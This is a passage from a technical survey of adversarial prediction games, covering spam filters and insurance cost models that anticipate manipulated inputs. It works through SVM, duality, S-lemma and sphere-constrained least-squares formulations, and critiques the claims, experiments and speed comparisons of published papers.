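Suppose that $w = (2,1)$, $\rho_A = 10$, and all emails have equal weight, so $c_{A,i} = 1/n$. Then $\tau = -0.1$. An email at $(1,0)$ has a score of 2. The attacker moves it by $-0.1\times(2,1)$ to $(0.8,-0.1)$, which lowers its score to 1.5. Leaving out the common factor $1/n$, the attacker gains 0.5 from the lower score and loses $10\times\frac12\times 0.05 = 0.25$ to the penalty for changing the email. Moving it twice as far would raise both the gain and the penalty to 1, which is no better than leaving the email alone.

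The score of every other email falls by 0.5 as well, whether it is spam or not. In general, with equal weights, all scores fall by

$$\kappa = \frac{\|w\|^2}{\rho_A}.$$

Now suppose that the defender uses the hinge loss, $\max(0,\,1-yz)$. This is zero when an email is on the correct side of the boundary with a score of at least 1 in absolute value, and it grows linearly as the score moves the wrong way. Minimising the hinge loss plus the penalty on large weights gives the support vector machine (SVM), a standard classifier whose training problem is a convex quadratic program. Each email gets a variable $\xi_i$ for its loss, and linear constraints make $\xi_i$ at least as large as the hinge loss. Against the linear attacker, these constraints become

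$$\xi_i \ge 0, \qquad y_i\,w\cdot\varphi(x_i) \;\ge\; 1 + y_i\kappa - \xi_i.$$

A spam email now incurs no loss if its original score is at least $1+\kappa$, and a legitimate one incurs none if its score is at most $-(1-\kappa)$. With $\kappa = 0.5$, the cutoffs are 1.5 and −0.5. The margin is wider on the spam side to allow for the expected fall in scores. Brückner and Scheffer point out that these constraints have the form of an SVM with uneven margins, which Li and Shawe-Taylor introduced in 2003 for sorting Chinese documents. As the penalty for changing an email rises, $\kappa$ approaches zero and the classifier becomes an ordinary SVM.

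### The shift depends on the weights

If $\kappa$ were a fixed number, all the constraints would be linear and the defender would have a convex quadratic program. But $\kappa$ equals $\|w\|^2/\rho_A$, and the defender is choosing $w$. The constraints for spam and for legitimate mail are really

$$\xi_i \ge 1 - w\cdot\varphi(x_i) + \frac{\|w\|^2}{\rho_A} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \xi_i \ge 1 + w\cdot\varphi(x_i) - \frac{\|w\|^2}{\rho_A}.$$

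The right-hand side is a convex function for spam and a concave one for legitimate mail, so only the spam constraint is convex.

This can produce separate optima. Suppose there is a single legitimate email with one feature, whose value is 0, and that $\rho_A = 10$ and $\rho_D = 0.1$. If the filter's weight is 0, the email stays where it is and scores 0, so the defender's loss is 1. If the weight is about 3.16, the sender moves the feature to −0.316 and the score falls to −1. The hinge loss is then zero, leaving only the penalty on the weight, which is 0.5. A weight of −3.16 does equally well. The two best weights therefore have a worse one, 0, halfway between them, which cannot happen in a convex problem. Raising $\rho_D$ to 0.2 or more penalizes large weights enough to make this example convex, so convexity depends on the parameters.

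Both solutions are odd because the filter gives weight to a feature that carries no information about the email and relies on a legitimate sender making an extra effort to avoid being blocked. Dong, Roth and colleagues (2017), in *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences*, criticise earlier models for this reason. In their version, only spammers respond to the filter, so the legitimate emails keep their ordinary linear constraints and only the convex constraints change. They prove that the defender's problem is convex for the hinge loss and for the logistic loss, a smooth alternative. The result covers squared distance and many other cost functions, including any norm of the change raised to a power greater than one.

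In Dong and colleagues' version, with squared distance and hinge loss, the spam constraints are quadratic, so the problem is not a quadratic program. It can be written as a second-order cone program, so a global optimum is still guaranteed. The defender must know the senders' original emails and costs to set it up. Dong and colleagues use convexity as a first step toward a harder problem, in which the defender learns over many rounds without knowing the original emails or the costs.

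Brückner and Scheffer also state that for every choice of fixed shifts in the uneven-margin SVM, which is a quadratic program, some attacker parameters make their original game equivalent, and vice versa. A defender could fix $\kappa = 0.5$, solve the quadratic program, and then work out which attacker's penalty would have produced that shift. If the solution has $\|w\|^2 = 5$, the attacker's penalty is 10, and if it has $\|w\|^2 = 2$, the penalty is 4. A defender who starts with an attacker's penalty of 10 would have to search for a value of $\kappa$ that fits. The match also generally requires a different defender's penalty $\rho_D$, because in the game the defender accounts for larger weights causing a larger shift, whereas the quadratic program treats the shift as fixed.

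A small change to the filter makes the quadratic program exact. Many SVMs add a constant $b$ to the score, which the penalty on large weights leaves out. Suppose that the attacker cannot change $b$ and that all emails have equal weight. The score after the attack is then

$$w\cdot\varphi(x_i) + b - \frac{\|w\|^2}{\rho_A}.$$

Substituting $b' = b - \|w\|^2/\rho_A$ turns the defender's problem into an ordinary SVM with unknowns $w$ and $b'$. The defender can train this SVM as usual and then add $\|w\|^2/\rho_A$ to $b'$ to cancel the attack. This works because a linear attacker lowers every score by the same amount, so the defender only has to move the boundary.

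### A logistic attacker

A spammer whose email already gets through has little reason to change it. Brückner and Scheffer model this with the logistic loss $\ell_A(z) = \log(1+e^z)$, whose derivative is close to 1 for high scores and close to 0 for low ones. With the same weights and penalty for changes as before, an email with a score of 2 drops to about 1.59, while one with a score of −2 drops only to about −2.06.

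The difference also appears in real emails. Brückner and Scheffer counted the changes that the model's senders would make at several values of the penalty on changes, $\rho_A$. At $\rho_A = 4$, senders added an average of 14.6 words to each spam email and deleted 17.6, but added only 1.4 words to each legitimate email and deleted 1.6. At $\rho_A = 64$, they still added 7.1 words to spam and deleted 8.7, while legitimate emails hardly changed. The model allows legitimate senders to change their emails too, but they have little to gain because the filter already lets their mail through.

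The more realistic attacker makes the defender's problem harder. Each $\tau_i$ now depends on $w$ through the equation

$$\tau_i\Big(1+e^{-w\cdot\varphi(x_i)-\tau_i\|w\|^2}\Big) + \frac{n\,c_{A,i}}{\rho_A} = 0.$$

These constraints are smooth but not jointly convex in $w$ and $\tau_i$. Brückner and Scheffer propose sequential quadratic programming (SQP). At each step, SQP solves a quadratic program that approximates the problem near the current solution, then uses the answer to choose the next step. They prove that if both losses are smooth enough, SQP can reach a point that satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which extend the rule that the slope is zero at a minimum to problems with constraints. This does not guarantee the best solution to the original problem, because such a point may be only a local optimum, like the commitment to $p=1$ in the 2-by-2 game, or not an optimum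 at all.

Theorem 1 of the 2011 paper generally produces a non-convex program. This takes the form of a quadratic program only for a linear attacker and a hinge-loss defender, with the shift held fixed. Naveiro and Ríos Insua therefore go too far in saying that the paper's game "can be reformulated as a quadratic program", though they are right to call it a very particular type of game, since the theorem requires a convex attacker loss, a squared-distance cost and free movement. The similar names of quadratic programming and SQP may have contributed to the confusion. A prediction game can have a guaranteed best solution without being a quadratic program. Dong and colleagues' version is one example. Another is the game with squared loss on both sides, for which *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality* (2026) is among the works that offer a globally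 optimal method.

### Results on spam

Brückner and Scheffer compared filters trained against linear, logistic and worst-case attackers. The worst-case attacker has the loss $\ell_A = -\ell_D$, as in a zero-sum game. If the defender's loss is convex but not linear, the attacker's loss is concave and Theorem 1 does not apply. The defender can instead adjust $w$ by gradient descent, recomputing the attacker's reply at every step.

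The tests used four email collections: 169,612 emails from an email service provider, 128,117 from mailing lists, 108,178 from private mailboxes, and 75,496 from the public TREC 2007 benchmark. For each collection, Brückner and Scheffer drew 200 spam and 200 legitimate emails from the oldest 4,000, trained every filter on them, and repeated this 20 times. They split the later emails into 20 chronological groups and measured performance on each group by the F-measure, which combines the share of blocked emails that are spam with the share of spam the filter blocks.

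Four collections with 20 groups each gave 80 comparisons for each pair of methods. The table shows how often each Stackelberg filter was significantly better, then how often it was significantly worse. The remaining comparisons showed no significant difference. Two of the other methods, the SVM and logistic regression, do not model the attacker. In the third, the Nash model, both players move at the same time.

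| Attacker assumed in training | Against the SVM | Against logistic regression | Against the Nash model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 69:6 | 57:5 | 16:14 |
| Linear | 54:6 | 48:6 | 17:33 |
| Worst-case | 50:8 | 29:0 | 2:57 |

Planning for an attacker clearly helped. All three Stackelberg filters also did well against logistic regression, which is the fairer baseline because the filters used the same logistic loss for the defender. The choice of attacker mattered too. The filter trained for the worst case lost to the logistic-attacker filter 48 times and beat it 9 times, which fits the complaint that zero-sum models are too pessimistic about spammers. The order of moves mattered much less, since the best Stackelberg filter performed about as well as the Nash model.

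These counts measure how often one filter beat another, but not by how much. The 80 comparisons are also not fully independent, because the same trained filters faced all 20 groups in a collection.

On TREC 2007, the game models gained little over logistic regression. The emails in that collection span only about three months, and Brückner and Scheffer suspect that the training and test emails were nearly alike. The gains were larger on the other collections, which cover years of change in email, some of it caused by spammers adapting to filters in general. But nobody wrote the test emails in response to these particular filters, so the experiments show that the game models cope better with change over time, but not how they would fare against an attacker who had studied them.

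The game models took much longer to train than the SVM or logistic regression. Brückner and Scheffer trained the filters on between 50 and 3,200 emails from the service provider's collection. The linear-attacker filter was the fastest of the game models. As the training set grew, the gap in running time widened and the advantage in accuracy shrank.

The defender always used the logistic loss, so none of these results come from the hinge-loss problem that resembles a quadratic program. The closest evidence is from the linear attacker. The filter trained against it lost to the one trained against the logistic attacker 23 times and won 10 times. *A Single-Loop Gradient Algorithm for Pessimistic Bilevel Optimization via Smooth Approximation* (2025) uses hinge loss in a game with four email collections, including TREC 2007, but it does not test the quadratic program either, because its attacker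 also has a hinge loss and its solution method is gradient-based.

### Zero-sum games and duality

Theorem 1 does not cover a zero-sum attacker. But if the defender's loss is convex in $w$ for each possible attack, its loss under the worst attack is also convex, because the maximum of convex functions is convex. The defender still has to compute that maximum. If the attacker's problem is a linear program, duality can combine it with the defender's problem into a single minimization.

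*Nightmare at Test Time* (Globerson and Roweis, 2006) uses this approach against an attacker who can delete up to $K$ features from each example by setting them to zero. For example, a spammer might leave out the words that mark an email as spam. Feature $j$ contributes $y\,w_j x_j$ toward the correct classification, so the attacker deletes the $K$ features with the largest contributions.

Suppose an email has four features that contribute 3, 2, 1 and −1. Their total is 5, so the filter classifies the email correctly with room to spare. An attacker with $K=2$ deletes the first two, which lowers the total to 0 and raises the hinge loss from 0 to 1. The damage, 5, is the answer to the linear program

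$$\max_\alpha \sum_j \alpha_j\,y\,w_j x_j \quad\text{subject to}\quad 0\le\alpha_j\le 1,\;\; \sum_j\alpha_j = K,$$

where $\alpha_j = 1$ means that the attacker deletes feature $j$. Fractions are allowed, but they don't help the attacker, because some optimal solution always consists of whole numbers.

Every linear program has a dual, a second linear program that bounds the answer to the first. Here the dual is

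$$\min_{z,\,v}\; Kz + \sum_j v_j \quad\text{subject to}\quad z+v_j \ge y\,w_j x_j,\;\; v_j\ge 0.$$

The variable $z$ counts once for each allowed deletion, and $v_j$ covers any amount by which feature $j$'s contribution exceeds $z$. Any values that satisfy the constraints give an upper limit on the damage. With $z=3$ and every $v_j=0$, the limit is 6. With $z=2$, $v_1=1$ and every other $v_j=0$, it is 5, which is exactly the damage. The lowest limit from the dual always equals the answer to the original problem.

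Globerson and Roweis put this limit into the defender's problem in place of the attacker's maximum. The defender is minimising its loss, so minimising over $w$, $z$ and $v$ together picks the lowest limit, and the two nested problems become one. The objective is quadratic because of the penalty on large weights, and the constraints are all linear because the data $x$ and $y$ are fixed. This makes the problem a convex quadratic program, and its solution is the linear classifier that minimises the penalty and the worst-case hinge loss together.

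This step relies on the game being zero-sum. If the attacker had another goal, the dual would bound the attacker's payoff, and minimising that bound would not minimise the defender's loss.

The quadratic program is much larger than an ordinary SVM because it needs an extra variable for each feature of each email. With 1,000 emails and 1,000 features, it has about a million variables, compared with about 2,000 for the SVM. Globerson and Roweis considered problems of this size feasible in 2006, since each constraint involves only a small share of the variables.

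The problem becomes harder if the attacker must delete the same $K$ features from every email, even though this restriction makes the attacker weaker. The defender's problem is still convex, but the attacker now maximises a sum of hinge losses over all the emails at once, which is not a linear program. Globerson and Roweis know of no efficient way to solve it. One could try every set of $K$ features, but they found that $K$ often had to be around 10, and there are about 43 billion ways to choose 10 features from 57.

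Their experiments used very small training sets. On pairs of handwritten digits, with 50 training images of each digit, the classifier's error rate rose more slowly than an SVM's as random pixels were removed from the test images. Because the pixels were random, this result concerns missing data rather than an attacker who picks the most damaging deletions. On a public spam collection with 57 features, the classifier did better than an SVM even when no features were missing. On a second collection, from one researcher's mailbox, it did better until about 20 of the 185 features were missing, after which both classifiers did no better than always guessing the more common class. *Learning to Classify with Missing and Corrupted Features* uses linear programming to solve an approximation of a similar problem.

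### Linked pages and linked accounts

The same technique works for some classifiers that label many items together. A page that links to spam is more likely to be spam, so a classifier can do better by considering links as well as words. In *Convex Adversarial Collective Classification*, Torkamani and Lowd (2013) train such a classifier against an attacker who can change a limited number of yes-or-no attributes, such as whether a particular word appears. They assume that linked items tend to have the same label.

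Torkamani (2013), a longer report with the same title, gives the derivation. The defender wants the correct set of labels to score higher than any alternative set, by a margin that grows with the number of labels that differ. The attacker looks for the combination of altered attributes and wrong labels that violates this requirement most. The score multiplies attributes by labels, so Torkamani replaces each product with a new variable that cannot exceed either factor, and allows fractional values. The attacker's problem is then a linear program, and replacing it with its dual makes the training problem a convex quadratic program.

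With two labels, this is exact because the linear program always has an optimal solution in whole numbers. The proof does not cover more than two labels, but every solution in the experiments on news articles with four labels was still in whole numbers. The solution is optimal for the margin loss, which is a substitute for the error rate. Torkamani notes that even finding the attack that causes the most errors is typically NP-hard, so the simulated attacker in the experiments also maximised the margin loss.

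The experiments covered artificial networks, political blogs and news articles, with an attacker who could alter up to 25% of the attributes. The robust classifier had the lowest error at almost every attack strength. Tuning it for an attacker who could alter 20% of attributes raised its error without an attack by less than one percentage point on the artificial networks and news articles, and slightly lowered it on the blogs. An ordinary classifier that used the links but was not trained for an attack eventually did worse than one that ignored them, because the links spread mistakes once enough pages had the wrong label. Most of the programs took less than a minute on a single processor core. However, the tests used the same attacker that the robust classifier was trained against, so they confirm only that the method works within its own model.

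In this model, the attacker cannot add or remove links, although spammers often create links to make a site look respectable. Allowing such changes would break the structure behind the proof, because a link makes two pages more likely to share a label without favouring either label. Torkamani expected that a version with changing links would almost certainly not be convex.

Zhou and Vorobeychik (2020) took up that problem in *Robust Collective Classification against Structural Attacks*. Their attacker deletes a limited number of links and, in an extended version, also adds links between items with different labels. Whether a link counts now depends on three yes-or-no choices, which are the labels of the two items and whether the link is there. Zhou and Vorobeychik replace the product of the three with one variable, allow fractions, and take the dual, which again gives a convex quadratic program.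 But the attacker's linear program may now have a fractional optimum, which describes an impossible attack such as deleting half a link. The quadratic program then minimises an upper bound on the defender's worst-case objective instead of the objective itself. A solver can find the program's exact optimum, but that may not be the best classifier for the original game. Zhou and Vorobeychik prove a limit on the gap between the upper bound and the true objective, and in their experiments the resulting classifier lost accuracy much more slowly under attack than one trained without an attacker in mind.

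## What can be solved exactly when both sides use squared loss?

An insurer that predicts medical costs faces a milder opponent than a spam filter does, because a customer who misreports information wants a somewhat lower quote and has no interest in making the insurer's predictions as wrong as possible. *Optimal Learning from Verified Training Data* (Bishop, Gerding and Tran-Thanh, 2020) models this as a prediction game with squared loss on both sides. An algorithm can find the global optimum of the defender's problem, even though the problem is not a convex quadratic program.

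Each example has three parts: the features $x$, the true value $y$ that the defender wants to predict, and the target $z$ that the attacker would like the defender to predict instead. The defender commits to a weight vector $w$ and predicts $w\cdot x$. The attacker sees $w$ and replaces $x$ with the $\hat x$ that minimises

$$(w\cdot\hat x - z)^2 + \gamma\,\|\hat x - x\|^2,$$

where $\gamma$ is the price of changing the data. The defender trains on honest examples, which it may have paid somebody to verify, and the attackers alter only the data that arrive after training.

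Let $p = w\cdot\hat x$ be the prediction after the attack. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\hat x = x + \frac{z-p}{\gamma}\,w.$$

As in the general prediction game, the attacker moves the example along the weight vector. Taking the product of both sides with $w$, and writing $\alpha = \|w\|^2/\gamma$, gives $p = w\cdot x + \alpha(z-p)$, and so

$$p = \frac{w\cdot x + \alpha z}{1+\alpha}.$$

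After the attack, the model's prediction is a weighted average of its prediction on the original features and the attacker's target. Larger model weights bring the prediction closer to the target, because the same small change in a feature then moves the prediction more.

With the examples stacked in a matrix $X$ and vectors $y$ and $z$, the defender's problem becomes

$$\min_{w}\; \frac{\|Xw + \alpha z - (1+\alpha)y\|^2}{(1+\alpha)^2}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\|w\|^2}{\gamma}.$$

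If $\alpha$ is treated as an extra unknown, the numerator and denominator are both quadratic. But the solution must lie on the bowl-shaped surface $\alpha = \|w\|^2/\gamma$, and a straight line between two points on that surface leaves it. The problem is therefore to optimize a ratio of quadratics over a non-convex set.

### One customer, then two

Suppose there is one customer with $x=1$, $y=0.4$ and $z=0$, and that $\gamma=1$. The prediction after the attack is $w/(1+w^2)$. A defender who ignored the attack would choose $w=0.4$, which is correct for honest data, but the attack would lower the prediction to 0.345. Both $w=0.5$ and $w=2$ make the prediction after the attack exactly 0.4. With $w=2$, the customer lowers the prediction from 2 to 0.4. The loss is higher between these two solutions (at $w=1$ the prediction is 0.5 and the loss is 0.01), so the problem is not convex.

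The two solutions are equally good in the model but not equally safe. If the customer told the truth after all, $w=0.5$ would predict 0.5 and $w=2$ would predict 2.

In this example, a method that moves downhill will usually reach a best solution because both minima have the same loss. If we add a second customer with $x=0$, $y=0.12$ and $z=0.2$, the total loss has a global minimum of about 0.0015 near $w=1.91$ and another local minimum of about 0.0059 near $w=0.55$. A defender who starts at $w=0$ and moves downhill in small steps stops at the second of these, where the loss is about four times as high.

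### Bisection and the S-lemma

Bishop and colleagues avoid this trap with a method that Dinkelbach published for fractions in 1967. Pick a number $q$ and ask whether any $w$ achieves a loss below $q$. Since the denominator is positive, that is the same as asking whether

$$\|Xw + \alpha z - (1+\alpha)y\|^2 - q\,(1+\alpha)^2$$

is negative anywhere on the surface. The fraction has gone, and only a quadratic function remains. The lowest achievable loss lies between zero and $\|y\|^2$, the loss of a defender who always predicts zero. Each answer halves the interval. In the example with two customers, $\|y\|^2$ is 0.1744, and 19 questions are enough to find the lowest loss to within a millionth.

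Each question still involves a curved, non-convex surface. The S-lemma, a result about pairs of quadratic functions, handles this. Let $f$ and $h$ be quadratic functions, neither necessarily convex, where $h$ takes both positive and negative values and is not merely linear. Then $f$ is non-negative wherever $h=0$ exactly when there is a number $\lambda$ for which $f+\lambda h$ is non-negative everywhere.

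For example, let $h = w^2-\alpha$ and $f = \alpha - 2w + 1$. $f$ can be negative: at $w=1$, $\alpha=0$, it equals −1. But $f + h = w^2-2w+1 = (w-1)^2$ is non-negative everywhere. Since $h$ is zero on the curve $\alpha=w^2$, $f$ equals $f + h$ there, so $f$ is non-negative on the curve.

One direction of the lemma is clear from this example, since $f$ passes the test if such a $\lambda$ exists. The useful direction is the converse, which guarantees that a suitable $\lambda$ exists whenever $f$ passes. A quadratic function is non-negative everywhere exactly when the symmetric matrix $M$ of its coefficients is positive semidefinite, meaning that $v^\top M v\ge 0$ for every vector $v$. This is the constraint in a semidefinite program, so each of Dinkelbach's questions becomes a semidefinite program whose matrix has $n+2$ rows for $n$ features. The answer is correct for the whole surface, not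 just near a starting point.

### What the insurance experiment measured

Bishop and colleagues tested the method on the medical costs of 1,338 people, using seven features that became 13 after they split categories such as region into yes-or-no columns. Modest attackers wanted a prediction $100 below their true cost, and severe attackers wanted one $300 below. They compared the method with ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights and is optimal against an attacker who only wants to cause errors. They also compared it with Brückner and Scheffer's formulation, which they solved with a general-purpose solver that may stop at a local solution.

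In ten-fold cross-validation, bisection had the lowest error at every value of $\gamma$. Against modest attackers with $\gamma$ above 0.4, its predictions were at least $45 more accurate on average than those of ridge regression. Against severe attackers with $\gamma$ above 0.5, the difference was at least $120. The local solver behaved erratically at higher values of $\gamma$. On a second dataset of 1,599 red wines, where producers wanted a rating of at least 6 or at least 8 out of 10, bisection again had the lowest error throughout.

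The insurance results depend heavily on how the experiment defines the attackers. As the weights grow, every prediction approaches the customer's target, which is exactly $100 or $300 below the true cost. The customers are in effect reporting their own costs, so a defender who knew nothing about medicine could reduce its typical error to about that amount simply by using very large weights, even though the costs range from $1,000 to $63,000. The experiment shows that the global method solves this game better than the alternatives do, but little can be concluded about real insurance from the dollar figures, because real customers rarely know next year's bill to the dollar.

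The defender also has to know the target $z$ of everyone in the training set. Bishop and colleagues call this a disadvantage of their approach, since it may be impossible to learn people's motives in advance.

### One program instead of thirty

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021) report in *Fast Algorithms for Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss* that the bisection method solved about 30 semidefinite programs per problem in their tests. They also point out that the proof of its guarantee assumes every program is solved exactly, which no numerical solver does, and that nobody had worked out how the small errors build up.

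Their remedy is to let the solver choose $q$. The lowest achievable loss is the largest number $\mu$ for which the quadratic function above, with $\mu$ in place of $q$, is never negative on the surface. By the S-lemma, the defender can find it by solving

$$\max_{\mu,\lambda}\; \mu \quad\text{subject to}\quad A - \mu B + \lambda C \;\text{ being positive semidefinite},$$

where $A$ holds the coefficients of the numerator, $B$ those of the denominator and $C$ those of the surface. Both unknown numbers enter linearly, so this is a single semidefinite program of nearly the same size as each of the thirty. The weights come from a system of linear equations, together with the requirement $\alpha=\|w\|^2/\gamma$. In the example with one customer, the linear equations reduce to the line $w = 0.4(1+\alpha)$, which meets the curve $\alpha=w^2$ at $w=0.5$ and $w=2$.

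Large semidefinite programs are slow, and Wang and colleagues found a way to avoid them too. They change coordinates so that the matrix in the constraint is zero except on its diagonal and in its last row and column. A matrix of this arrow shape is positive semidefinite under a short list of simple conditions, and these fit a second-order cone program, a more restricted class of problem that solvers can usually handle much faster. If $d_i$ are the diagonal entries of the transformed $A$, $b_i$ the entries along its edge and $c$ its corner, the best $\mu$ for a given $\lambda$ is

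$$\mu = \frac14\Big(c - \lambda - \sum_{i=1}^{n+1}\frac{b_i^2}{d_i+\lambda/\gamma}\Big).$$

On the range where every $d_i+\lambda/\gamma$ is positive, this is a concave function of one variable. Solving the whole bilevel game, with any number of features, therefore only requires finding this function's maximum. Each step of the solver now takes time proportional to $n$ instead of $n^3$.

However, the change of coordinates adds computing time because it requires a spectral decomposition, which computes all the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of a matrix with $n+1$ rows. With 6,000 features, the decomposition took about 11 seconds and the cone program took about three.

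### Least squares on a sphere

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss*, removed the spectral decomposition by changing the variables before doing anything else. They define

$$\tilde w = \frac{2w}{\sqrt\gamma\,(1+\alpha)}, \qquad \tilde\alpha = \frac{\alpha-1}{\alpha+1}.$$

A short calculation shows that $\|\tilde w\|^2+\tilde\alpha^2 = 1$, so every choice of weights corresponds to a point on a sphere of radius one. The prediction for each example becomes

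$$p_i = \frac{\sqrt\gamma}{2}\,x_i\cdot\tilde w + \frac{1+\tilde\alpha}{2}\,z_i,$$

which is linear in the new variables. The fraction has disappeared, and what is left is ordinary least squares, except that the solution has to lie on the sphere.

With one feature the sphere is a circle, so the example with one customer can be drawn. The prediction is half the horizontal coordinate, so it equals 0.4 along the vertical line $\tilde w = 0.8$. This line crosses the circle at $(0.8,-0.6)$ and $(0.8,0.6)$, which correspond to $w=0.5$ and $w=2$. The bottom of the circle, $(0,-1)$, corresponds to $w=0$. The top, $(0,1)$, corresponds to infinitely large weights, where every prediction equals the attacker's target. Wang and colleagues assume that some finite $w$ is optimal, and prove that the sphere then has an optimal point other than the top.

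A sphere is not a convex set either, but mathematicians have studied this kind of problem for decades, because a close relative of it appears inside many general optimisation methods. Write $r$ for the point $(\tilde w,\tilde\alpha)$ and the loss as $r^\top H r + 2g^\top r$ plus a constant. A point on the sphere is a global optimum exactly when some number $\lambda$ satisfies

$$(H+\lambda I)\,r = -g \qquad\text{and}\qquad H+\lambda I \;\text{ is positive semidefinite}.$$

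The equation on the left is the usual first-order condition, which means that the loss has zero slope along the sphere. The condition on the right distinguishes the global optimum from every other stationary point.

Wang and colleagues find such a point with a Krylov method, which searches a small set of directions built by repeatedly multiplying $g$ by $H$. The method doesn't need to decompose $H$, and each multiplication skips the zeros in the data. A version of it gets within $\epsilon$ of the lowest loss in a number of operations roughly proportional to the number of non-zero entries divided by $\sqrt\epsilon$. They also tried a method that follows the curvature of the sphere, but it was slower and is not guaranteed to reach the global optimum.

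The losses from both methods differed from the cone program's by at most 0.004% on the wine, insurance, residential building (372 buildings) and blog (52,397 posts) data. Such close agreement is expected because the methods solve the same problem, so the choice between them depends on speed.

An exact optimum on the training data does not show how well the defender will do on new data. In *Error Analysis of Spherically Constrained Least Squares Reformulation*, Li and Liu (2024) study how reliable the sphere method's predictor is. According to the summary in *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality*, the estimation error is bounded, provided the data follow certain probabilistic models. Li and Liu report that their experiments agree closely with the theory.

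### Does every flat spot count as a solution?

*Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality* (April 2026) keeps the sphere constraint but replaces the Krylov method with the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM). The algorithm uses two copies of $r$. It updates one by solving an unconstrained least-squares problem, puts the other on the sphere by rescaling it to length one, and gradually forces the two copies to match. The least-squares step uses the same matrix every time, so the solver can factorise it once and reuse the factors.

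The paper claims that any point satisfying the first-order (KKT) conditions of the sphere problem is globally optimal, and that ADMM therefore finds a global optimum. This is wrong, and the example with one customer is enough to show it. (The check that follows is not taken from any of these papers.)

At $w=1$, the point on the circle is $(1,0)$. The circle's tangent is vertical there and the loss depends only on the horizontal coordinate, so the slope along the circle is zero and the first-order condition holds. But the loss is 0.01, while $w=0.5$ and $w=2$ both achieve zero. The missing condition, that $H+\lambda I$ be positive semidefinite, rules out $w=1$. Here $H$ has 0.25 and 0 on its diagonal and $g = (-0.2,\,0)$, so the first-order equation gives $\lambda=-0.05$. The diagonal of $H+\lambda I$ is then 0.2 and −0.05, and a matrix with a negative diagonal entry is not positive semidefinite.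 At the two true optima, $\lambda$ is zero and the matrix is positive semidefinite.

The error comes from the paper's proof of strong duality. The proof sets the derivatives of the Lagrangian (the loss plus the constraints weighted by multipliers) to zero and assumes, without proving it, that the resulting point is the minimum. It also allows the multiplier on the sphere constraint to have either sign. The separate convergence proof shows only that ADMM's limit points satisfy the first-order conditions.

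The algorithm tends to drift away from $w=1$, where the loss is at a local peak, but it can still head toward a bad point. In the example with two customers, updates worked out by hand lead toward the local minimum near $w=0.55$, where the loss is four times the best possible. These updates start from the point for $w=0$, with the multiplier at zero and the algorithm's penalty parameter at 1.

None of this appears in the paper's experiments. On the wine, buildings and insurance data, ADMM's losses were within 0.01% of the cone program's, and on one version of the wine data it reached the same optimum for every penalty parameter tried. The algorithm may well work on most real problems, but it lacks the guarantee in the paper's title. A user can still get that guarantee for a particular run by computing $\lambda$ at the end and confirming that $H+\lambda I$ is positive semidefinite.

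### How much faster?

The papers report speed-ups of up to 20,000 and 26,000 times, but over different baselines and on different data. The table lists some of the largest gains, all on synthetic data. "Sparse" means only one entry in 10,000 is non-zero.

| Method | Examples × features | Time | Baseline | Baseline time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One semidefinite program (2021) | 1,000 × 2,000 | 178 s | Bisection | 7,496 s | 42 |
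| Cone program (2021) | 1,000 × 2,000 | 0.78 s | Bisection | 7,496 s | about 9,700 |
| Krylov method on the sphere (2022) | 5,000 × 10,000 | 1.56 s | Cone program | 94.5 s | 61 |
| Krylov method on the sphere (2022) | 15,000 × 30,000, sparse | 0.037 s | Cone program | 991 s | about 26,800 |
| ADMM (2026) | 15,000 × 30,000, sparse | 0.68 s | Cone program | 342 s | 501 |
| ADMM (2026) | 15,000 × 30,000, sparse | 0.68 s | Krylov method | 1.35 s | 2 |

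For the second row, Wang and colleagues report a ratio of 20,217, because they count only the 0.37 seconds for the cone program and list the 0.41 seconds for the spectral decomposition separately. Counting both times reduces the ratio to about 10,000. The gains were smaller on real data. On the blog posts, which have 281 features, the cone program was about 1,000 times faster than bisection.

The 2022 ratio of 26,800 includes the decomposition, which accounts for 912 of the 991 seconds. But examples in that test averaged only three non-zero features out of 30,000, and the Krylov method is faster when it can skip zeros. In the main tests, on data without zeros, it was 11 to 61 times faster than the cone program.

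The advantage of ADMM over the Krylov method is much less certain. ADMM was twice as fast on the sparse data in the table, but with 90,000 examples instead of 15,000, it took 9.0 seconds and the Krylov method took 2.8. On 5,000 examples with 10,000 features and no zeros, ADMM took 12.5 seconds and the Krylov method took 4.9. The Krylov method's time in the table is also puzzling. It took 1.35 seconds in 2026, compared with 0.037 seconds in 2022 on sparse data of the same size, even though the 2026 computer was newer and ran the cone program almost three times faster. If the 2022 time is representative, the Krylov method also beats ADMM on the sparse data in the table.

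These differences hardly matter for a defender with a few hundred features, because the cone program already takes a fraction of a second. With tens of thousands of features, the evidence for speed is stronger for the Krylov method, which is also proven to find a global optimum.

### What the class leaves out

All of these methods rely on the formula for the altered prediction, which needs a linear model. Bishop and colleagues describe an extension to kernel methods, which fit a linear model to a large set of derived features and can therefore represent curves. For ordinary least squares, the best kernel model is always a combination of the training examples, which keeps the problem small. Their algorithm for the game finds the best such combination, but a better model may exist, because the prediction in the game also depends on the length of $w$. They also assume that every point in the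 space of derived features corresponds to some real input. For neural networks, there is no closed-form reply.

As in the general prediction game, the attacker must be free to change every feature by any amount. If one feature is harder to fake than another, the defender can rescale it, and if a feature cannot change at all, its weight drops out of $\alpha$, which still leaves a single quadratic constraint for the S-lemma. But if features have limits, such as an age that cannot be negative or a smoking status that must be yes or no, the attacker's reply no longer follows the smooth formula above, and each limit adds constraints that the S-lemma for one constraint cannot handle.

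The spherical reformulation also requires the penalty $\gamma$ to be the same for every customer, because its change of variables uses one $\alpha$ for the whole dataset. If some customers can lie more easily than others, their values of $\alpha$ differ, and the defender's objective becomes a sum of fractions with different denominators instead of a single fraction.

The exact solution depends just as much on squared loss. It makes the attacker's first-order condition linear in $\hat x$, so the reply has a formula, and it makes the defender's numerator quadratic, so the S-lemma applies. The reply has no such formula if the attacker uses logistic loss, and the numerator is no longer quadratic if the defender uses hinge loss. Squared loss is natural for predicting costs, prices or ratings, but it suits a spam filter poorly because it penalises the filter for being too confident about an email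 it has classified correctly.

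## Why do exact solutions stop at these cases?

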